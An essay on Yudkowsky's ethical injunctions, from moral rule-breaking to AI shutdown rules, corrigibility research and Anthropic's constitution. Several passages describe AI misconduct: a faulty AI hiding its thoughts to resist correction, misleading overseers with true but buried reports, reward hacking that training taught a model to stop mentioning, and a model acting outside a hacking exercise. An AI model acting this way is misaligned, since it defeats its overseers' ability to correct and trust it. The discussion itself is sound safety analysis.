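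| Acts | Right | Wrong | Share that are right | Gain needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All temptations | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% | 999 times |
| Approved once | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% | 53 times |
| Approved again by an independent check with the same error rates | 90 | 250 | 27% | 2.8 times |
| Approved again by a check that repeats the same errors | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% | 53 times |

Most approved acts are wrong because wrong acts were so much more common to begin with. An independent second check helps a great deal, but people who recheck their own reasoning use the same brain, facts and motives. A colleague who shares their goals may not be much better. Yudkowsky noticed that people who brought him such calculations always wanted to loosen a rule. If they had been correcting for error, some of them should have ended up stricter.

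The figures also depend on how often breaking the rule is right. If it were right in 1 case in 10, an approved act would be right about 68% of the time, and a fixed rule would be much harder to defend.

Fallible judgment alone gives a rule only a price. Let *p* be the chance that an approved act is right, *G* the gain if it is right and *H* the harm if it is wrong. The act is worthwhile when

$$p \times G > (1-p) \times H$$

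At 1.9%, the gain has to be about 53 times the harm. Someone who thinks he is saving the human race will easily believe the gain is that large.

The rule becomes binding if *p*, the chance of being right, falls fast enough as the claimed gain rises. Suppose, again with invented figures, that *p* is 1.9% when the claimed gain is 50 times the harm, and halves each time the claimed gain doubles. Then *p* × *G* stays at 0.95 times the harm, so no claim is ever large enough to justify breaking the rule. This could be roughly true of enormous claims, since the same brain estimates the gain and approves the act. Yudkowsky cited Hanson's argument that hardly anyone can be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of people, so you probably aren't. But a few people do face very high stakes, and *p* may not fall that quickly.

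Trust is a better reason to make a rule absolute, because an exception for high stakes would destroy the benefit of trust where people need it most. There is also a practical reason to treat a rule as absolute when only a very large benefit could justify breaking it. Someone who allows such exceptions has to weigh the benefit against the harm whenever he is tempted, which is when his judgment is worst. In the invented example, refusing to weigh them prevents 4,995 wrong acts but gives up 95 right ones.

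Yudkowsky didn't settle whether ethical rules should hold without exception. On 20 October he doubted that he could endorse rules that bind in every possible state of knowledge, because keeping them could sometimes turn out too badly. The next day he wrote that if he wouldn't keep any of his ethics with the world at stake, he had no ethics at all. The two statements are consistent only if some rules hold whatever the stakes and others can be outweighed when the stakes are high enough. His arguments support putting promises and honesty in the first group and killing in the second, though he didn't divide them that way himself.

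### The sinking of the *Hydro*

His hardest case comes from the Second World War, which he takes from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. Knut Haukelid and three other saboteurs boarded a Norwegian civilian ferry, the *Hydro*, to destroy a shipment of heavy water for the German nuclear programme. A watchman found them. Haukelid told him they were escaping the Gestapo, and the watchman immediately agreed to overlook them. Haukelid considered warning him but decided that this might endanger the mission, so he only thanked him and shook his hand. The ferry sank in the deepest part of the lake. Eighteen people died and 29 survived.

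In the same post, Yudkowsky had just given "never murder an innocent person who's helped you" as a model injunction. Yet he wrote that he couldn't say a word against Haukelid, even though Germany very likely wouldn't have got the bomb anyway. He was treating the rule as one that a large enough benefit could override. With the invented figures, causing 18 deaths would be justified only if it saved about 950 lives, and an atomic bomb dropped on a city would kill far more. Haukelid also had little to gain personally, so the argument from corrupted hardware applies less to him than to a man who robs a bank for charity.

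Yudkowsky later said that spies sometimes have legitimate cause to kill people who helped them, but that they have probably done it far more often than was justified. He thought it mattered that people can write down a code for soldiers and spies and ask society to accept it, while no such code allows someone to rob a bank to stop global warming.

Alexander brought up Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and didn't report it as an attack. Alexander was glad that Petrov had never read Yudkowsky's post. Yudkowsky replied that the Soviets censured Petrov although he did the right thing, and that perhaps nobody should want a written policy of rewarding officers who ignore orders in a nuclear crisis. He was sympathetic to a similar view of torture, in which the state always prosecutes torturers, and anyone who thinks a case is important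 enough to justify torture should be willing to go to prison for it. Under this approach, people who break the rule must accept being punished for it. That discourages people acting for their own advantage, but it won't stop a sincere fanatic.

### Which rules deserve protection?

Hanson asked how anyone should choose which rules almost nobody may think themselves clever enough to break. He noted that a society might well include "Never question our noble leader", and that many Christians have heard that God's plan is too subtle for them to find fault with. Yudkowsky answered that such deference would make sense if people had a long history of causing disasters by rejecting God's plan and doing something else. Instead, he said, people announce that God's plan is X, and then X causes the disaster. He added that his own injunctions contain no clause against reconsidering them.

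This lets Hanson test a rule by whether breaking it has usually turned out badly. But the noble leader may control the history books, and Yudkowsky had already accepted that winners distort the record. His argument from corrupted hardware also supports a second test, which he didn't mention. Rulers are as prone as rebels to self-serving beliefs, so people should be suspicious of any rule that mainly protects whoever made it.

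Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, objected that "Shut up and do the impossible!" and the rule against murdering a helper "even if it's the right thing to do" were conceptually confused if taken literally. He proposed saying that you should never do X, even if you are extremely confident that it is right. Yudkowsky replied that this weaker wording sounds merely clever, as if you could reliably tell what seems right from what is right. He thought only the paradoxical wording conveys that you may be giving up a real opportunity to do good. Ord answered that cults also make plain advice sound profound by phrasing it as a paradox, and Yudkowsky wondered whether they disagreed only about style.

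Ord's version is clearer, and it captures the arguments from bias and unforeseen disaster, both of which are about being wrong. It doesn't capture the argument from the confessional. The priest may be certain, and correct, that calling the police would save lives this time. He keeps silent because a policy of silence does more good than a policy of making exceptions. Put literally, the argument is that the best policy sometimes requires an act that isn't the best one available.

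### Fraud, misleading articles and violence

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud a year later. He had been a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In *We Must Be Very Clear*, posted on the EA Forum while the facts about the collapse were still coming out, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022) argued that fraud for good causes was unacceptable. He called himself about as hardcore a utilitarian as it is possible to be, and borrowed Yudkowsky's phrase about corrupted hardware. He added that a credible commitment never to commit fraud makes people easier to trust, and that the damage to customers and the movement would probably outweigh FTX's donations.

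A commenter objected that the value of such a commitment can't be infinite, and that a few billion dollars is a lot of money for charity. Others answered that if Bankman-Fried had used fraud to rescue his trading firm, he had destroyed billions in future donations, and that he could have taken lawful risks instead. One founder publicly promised never to commit fraud, but another reader pointed out that anyone planning a fraud would say the same. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, sent a more credible signal by saying it intended to return a $1.25 million FTX grant to the exchange's customers or creditors.

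FTX fits Yudkowsky's warning, but one case can't show how often fraud for good causes backfires, because successful frauds stay hidden. It also doesn't show that Bankman-Fried committed fraud because he was a consequentialist. Yudkowsky had published the warning 14 years earlier and effective altruists knew it well, so the case does show that the warning doesn't protect against people who don't follow it.

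*"Naive Consequentialism" as a Thought-Terminating Cliche* (October 2025), a LessWrong post, argues that people also have biases against breaking rules. Its example is someone who fears extinction from AI and could slow development by publishing alarming articles about AI's water use and carbon emissions, though he finds the environmental case unconvincing. He would gain almost nothing personally from the articles, and writing them would ruin his image of himself as an honest thinker. People also judge rule-breakers harshly, which gives him another reason to refuse. The post accepts that he should distrust a plan to seize the presidency, but argues that there is no reason to assume he is biased in favour of the articles.

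This is a good objection to the argument from corrupted hardware, and it follows from Yudkowsky's own remark that minds with the opposite bias would need the opposite rule. In the invented example, if the writer's reluctance meant that he approved 0.5% of wrong acts instead of 5%, the chance that an approved act was right would rise from 1.9% to 16%. The gain needed to justify acting would drop from 53 times the harm to about 5 times. But the other two arguments still apply to the writer. Readers may discover that he didn't believe what he wrote, and they would then have good reason to doubt his sincere warnings about extinction.

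In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), Yudkowsky accepted that government ultimately rests on force, but distinguished between two "shapes" of violence. According to Askwho Casts AI's summary of the essay, he argued for a global treaty restricting the specialised hardware behind frontier AI, and opposed extralegal violence because stopping a single company, researcher or national datacentre would not change the course of AI development.

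That argument is about results, so it should persuade even a naive consequentialist who accepts the forecast. Someone who thinks his own attack would be an exception needs the reasons in the 2008 posts. He may want to see himself as humanity's rescuer, and the attack could set back the treaty in ways he hasn't foreseen. Governments would also have less reason to trust campaigners who might turn to violence whenever they thought the stakes were high enough.

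## Whether an AI should have such rules

Yudkowsky thought a finished Friendly AI could do without the fixed rules that humans need. But he wanted an unfinished AI to follow at least one rule without question: if it ever decides that deceiving its programmers is right, it shuts itself down. These positions are compatible because the rules guard against bad reasoning. He expected a finished AI to reason well, while an unfinished one may have a faulty goal that nobody has noticed.

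### Would power corrupt an AI?

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't be alarmed if a Friendly AI judged it right to push one person in front of a train to save five. He expected any decent superintelligence to find a better third option. If there was none, he wanted the AI to consider the side effects too, including what people who heard the story might do. He saw no need for an absolute ban, because he regarded corruption by power as a human adaptation that wouldn't appear by itself in a Friendly AI's code.

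Phil Goetz asked whether corruption comes from the peculiar history of human evolution or from general pressures that would also affect competing AIs. He suspected that Yudkowsky's argument held only for a solitary Friendly AI in complete control of the world. Another commenter, Kaj, replied that an AI wouldn't need to evolve a lasting taste for power, since it could adopt a useful behaviour and drop it later. Goetz then asked whether AIs would face situations where corruption is the best strategy in game-theoretic terms. If so, he said, it doesn't matter whether the behaviour evolved or an AI reasoned it out in a millisecond. Kaj agreed that this could happen.

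Goetz was right that an AI without the human bias might still act as corrupt humans do. It could judge the results accurately and seize power because power really would serve its goals. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which listed the ability to get things done as a subgoal that arises under many different final goals, even if nobody designs it in.

It may be harmless for a single Friendly AI to take power, since it would use that power for humanity's benefit. Several competing AIs could face something like the Prisoner's Dilemma if each had reason to grab resources first. They would then need to be able to trust each other's promises. Yudkowsky's argument about the priest and the killer doesn't depend on human bias, so even finished AIs might have reason to keep some rules without exception.

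A commenter called Nancy imagined a Friendly AI that believed it was humanity's only protection against hostile AIs. She wrote, perhaps ironically, that it would surely be justified in killing a million or so people to protect itself, and that she wouldn't question the judgment of something smarter and less biased than she was. Another commenter, Richard, thought that a superintelligence with no rivals could stay in power easily and would be very unlikely to need to kill millions. But a faulty AI could give the same justification, and humans might be unable to tell it from a Friendly one, so exempting a finished AI from the rules is safe only if somebody can establish that it is finished.

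Yudkowsky also assumed that the programmers would know what they were putting into the AI. One reader pointed out that corrupted humans would be writing the program. Another answered that the programmers were unlikely to insert their bias toward power deliberately, though they might insert "something vaguely analogous accidentally". Developers now train language models on huge amounts of human writing, which makes such an accident much more likely. A model that learns to predict what people write has to learn how they excuse self-serving acts. It won't necessarily act on those excuses, and later training can discourage it from doing so. But the bias could now come from the training data, so the comparison with bleeding transistors doesn't apply to these models.

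Recent misbehaviour by AI models fits Goetz's objection better than it fits an inherited love of power. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked the company's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. A model with no love of power could do this if it pursued its task without enough regard for the people it affected.

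### How the shutdown rule works

*Ethical Injunctions* describes an AI that can rewrite its own code while its programmers are still loading and testing its goals. Suppose they make a mistake, and the AI wants to fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. It won't want them to correct the mistake, because a corrected AI would make fewer smiley faces. If it is clever enough, it will realise that hiding its thoughts would help it avoid correction. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the AI would carry out a controlled shutdown if it decided that fooling its programmers was the right thing to do.

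The rule treats that decision as evidence. Many faulty goals would give an AI a reason to deceive its programmers, while an AI whose goals were developing as intended would seldom have one. If *F* means that the goal is faulty and *D* that the AI has decided to deceive, then

$$P(F \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(D \mid F)\,P(F) + P(D \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F)}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of unfinished AIs have a faulty goal. Half of the faulty ones decide to deceive their programmers, but only 1 in 1,000 of the sound ones do. An AI that decides to deceive them then has a 98% chance of being faulty. If 1 in 10 sound AIs decided to deceive, perhaps because their programmers were criminals, the chance would be only 36%. The rule therefore depends on having programmers whom a sound AI would rarely need to deceive.

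The AI also needs a reason to keep the rule when it rewrites itself. An AI that treated its present goals as final would see the rule as an obstacle and delete it. Yudkowsky proposed an AI whose goal system "knows it's incomplete" and which cares what the programmers were trying to build. While working properly, such an AI can see that if a later version decided to deceive the programmers, that version would probably be broken. It wants that version to stop, much as someone going out drinking might give a friend the car keys.

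Once the fault has occurred, the shutdown has to be automatic. If the AI got another chance to decide whether to shut down, it would judge by its faulty goal, conclude that stopping would mean fewer smiley faces, and carry on. Showing it all the arguments for the rule wouldn't help, because it would weigh them by the same goal. Yudkowsky used this case to explain why he distrusted people who wanted to redo a moral calculation after allowing for their own bias.

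One reader objected to the word "controlled" because an orderly shutdown relies on the AI's own software, which the programmers should presume is corrupted. The reader preferred to pull the plug or take an axe to the processor. Another guessed that Yudkowsky wanted an orderly shutdown in case people's lives depended on systems the AI was running. Both concerns are reasonable, and a real design would probably need a way to cut the power if the orderly shutdown failed.

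### The limits Yudkowsky set

In "Ethics Notes", Yudkowsky explained that the rule shouldn't protect itself by changing the AI's goals or taking control of the source code so that later versions kept it. He found the idea of a self-protecting rule frightening and joked that "there ought to be an injunction against it!" He was willing to have certain changes to the code trigger a shutdown, but otherwise thought each version should keep the rule only because ordinary reasoning about its own unfinished state still supported it. One reader was relieved, having feared that he meant to write a set of moral laws into the AI permanently.

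He also meant the rule to be temporary. A finished AI has to know that it is finished, and then discard every injunction that assumes its programmers know better. Yudkowsky had worked on this problem in *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. An immature AI that thinks it has outgrown the rule is probably malfunctioning, like a human who thinks he is too altruistic for power to corrupt him. The paper considered letting the AI drop the rule once it was far more intelligent than a human, with a healthy margin for error. Yudkowsky thought this was probably safe because an AI, unlike a human, wouldn't be tempted to overestimate itself when a rule became inconvenient.

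The safety of the handover therefore depends on his claim that AIs won't inherit human bias. If a model has learned to overrate itself from human writing, its belief that it has outgrown the rule is poor evidence that it has, and its programmers would need another way to check.

Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't yet know the mathematics needed to build such a rule. It looked possible to him, but "for now it's only a dream". In particular, he didn't know how to handle an AI deciding whether its next version should contain the rule. He said he would try to build one only after working out the mathematics, because nobody could get away with adding it as an improvised patch. *Ethical Injunctions* gives a reason to want a shutdown rule and a rough specification for one, but no method of building it.

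### Getting around the rule

Tyrrell McAllister, another commenter, doubted that the rule would work even if somebody could build it. He asked whether it amounted to a separate, simpler AI watching the main one. If so, the main AI might find an unforeseen way around the watcher. He compared this to shoplifters who tell themselves that a shop never rightfully owned its goods because it exploited the workers who made them. They persuade themselves that what they are doing isn't theft, rather than that theft is justified in their case.

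Yudkowsky answered that there was "not an AI inside the AI". He assumed programmers would have direct access to the AI's representation of its own decisions. An outside observer might not see that a series of actions would end in torture, but programmers looking inside the system could recognise an intention to torture or to get around the rule. He thought they could describe such an intention more simply than they could describe the system that produced it.

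McAllister then pictured the rule as a set of tests for forbidden thoughts. An AI that wants some result, and foresees that one plan would lead it to a forbidden thought, will look for a different plan. Often the programmers want this, since a decent person also looks for ways to get things done without doing wrong. But the AI may also find a plan that passes every test, even though the programmers would have forbidden it if they had thought of it. An unfinished AI might not know that they would object, or might not care.

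Suppose an AI wants to stop its programmers from noticing a change in its goals. It could send them a thousand pages of accurate reports and put the important fact on page 700. Whether this triggers the rule depends on how the programmers have defined "deceive". A definition that covers only false statements would let the AI mislead them with true ones, but if the definition covers every failure to draw attention to something important, the AI may shut down whenever it writes a summary.

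McAllister's objection is strong because writing the tests requires some of the understanding that the programmers lack. If they could specify every kind of deception they would object to, they would already have solved a hard part of Friendly AI. A simpler test could still catch a faulty AI that formed a plain intention to lie before it had learned to avoid the test. It would be one safeguard among several, and the absence of a shutdown wouldn't prove that the AI's goals were sound.

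Google has reported a modern example of a related problem, from a small training run separate from any released model. The training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. Words associated with "reward hacking", which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the task, became 61% less frequent, but signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without the pressure, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate.

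The result suggests a danger in Yudkowsky's rule that he didn't discuss. After each shutdown, the programmers would repair the AI and start it again. If they judged a repair successful whenever the shutdowns stopped, they could end up selecting an AI that deceives them in a way the test misses. The result doesn't show that the model deliberately hid anything, since training may have made some words less likely without removing the behaviour they described. Yudkowsky had also assumed direct access to an AI's decisions, which written reasoning doesn't provide.

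### From injunctions to corrigibility

Yudkowsky had been thinking about such rules since *Creating Friendly AI*, which defines an injunction as a general planning rule, such as always leaving early for the airport, that you follow even when it looks wrong in a particular case. An ethical injunction has no exceptions, because people or AIs are more likely to break it by mistake than for a good reason. His main example for an AI was a rule never to conceal its actions or thoughts from its programmers.

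Yudkowsky warned there that calling a rule unconditional doesn't strengthen it in an AI, though it can in a human who has sworn an oath. He also noted that an AI whose goals had already gone wrong might not care about the rule, while one with good goals might not need it. The rule's main use was to let the programmers and a sound AI work together against faulty versions of the AI that might come later. The 2008 post keeps this reasoning and adds the automatic shutdown.

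In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues studied a more precise version of the problem. They called an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, although most goals would give it a reason to resist. They imagined a shutdown button and asked what goal would make an AI stop when someone presses it, without making the AI either prevent the press or cause it. One proposal was to pay the AI for what it loses by stopping:

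$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + \theta & \text{if somebody presses it} \end{cases}$$

Here *U*<sub>N</sub> is the value of doing its normal work, *U*<sub>S</sub> is the value of shutting down, and *θ* is an amount added to the value of shutting down to make the two cases equally good in expectation. If normal work is worth 100 and shutting down is worth 10, *θ* is 90. The AI then gains nothing by guarding the button. But it also gains nothing by keeping the button connected, so it might build a successor without one if that saved a little effort. Yudkowsky had hoped in 2008 that an AI would use ordinary reasoning to carry the rule from one version to the next. This AI has no reason to do so, and the paper left the problem unsolved.

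Alex Turner returned to the argument from unreliable judgment in "Corrigibility as outside view" (2020), which links to *Ethical Injunctions*. He suggested that an AI could estimate how often systems like itself would be right when they concluded they should override humans. If they would usually be wrong, it should defer even when its own reasoning looks convincing. This helps an AI that wants to know about its flaws, but one that wants only smiley faces could accept that most systems like it have goals their makers didn't intend and still have no reason to stop.

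Formal work since then has made progress on parts of the problem. Elliott Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposed training AIs to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time, so that they wouldn't give anything up to delay a shutdown. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranked five separate goals, putting deferring to humans, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth and limiting side effects ahead of the AI's task. Nayebi proved a limit on how often the AI would break these priorities if it had learned each goal with only a small error.

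Nayebi's ranking comes closest to Yudkowsky's rule, because under it no benefit to the task can justify a lie. But the proof requires a nearly correct measure of truthfulness, and McAllister's objection was that programmers might not be able to write one. Nayebi also proved that no general procedure can determine whether an altered AI will ever stop being corrigible. Programmers can still verify particular designs or check behaviour over a limited period, but the result is a serious restriction for an AI that keeps rewriting itself.

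### Claude's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing how its Claude models should think and behave, which it uses to train them. The constitution generally puts not undermining human oversight ahead of Claude's other values, including its ethics. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. Yudkowsky gave the same reason for putting a shutdown rule in an unfinished AI, though this doesn't show that his posts influenced Anthropic.

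The constitution also contains a few firm rules, such as never helping to make biological weapons. Claude should follow them even when it meets a persuasive argument for breaking one, including an argument it thought of itself. It can admit that the argument is interesting and plausible and still refuse. If it becomes convinced that helping someone gain extreme power would be good, it should suspect that something has compromised or manipulated it. As in Yudkowsky's rule, reaching certain conclusions is a warning sign.

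Claude can always keep the firm rules by refusing to act, so it doesn't need to shut down. The larger difference is that Yudkowsky wanted a mechanism that would bypass the AI's goals once they had gone wrong, whereas Anthropic trains Claude to hold the priority as one of its own. A model with faulty values therefore has to rely at least partly on those values when it decides whether to comply. Outside monitoring can help, but the constitution itself can't stop a model that has failed to learn it.

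Anthropic gives a further reason that applies even if Claude is right that defying its overseers would do good. Claude might have strong evidence for this, but humans don't have that evidence, and Anthropic wants them to be able to trust Claude anyway. Yudkowsky's priest keeps silent for a similar reason. Anthropic's reason makes the priority on oversight harder to argue away, because a model can't escape it by proving that its judgment is good.

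Anthropic says it intends to give Claude more independence as trust grows. Under this approach, humans decide when an AI has outgrown its restrictions, whereas Yudkowsky's finished AI had to recognise this itself. Leaving the decision to humans is safer if a model may overestimate itself, but the humans need a reliable way to examine the model's values. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good values.

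METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They thought the company was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training, though keeping the risk low would depend more on these as the models become more capable.
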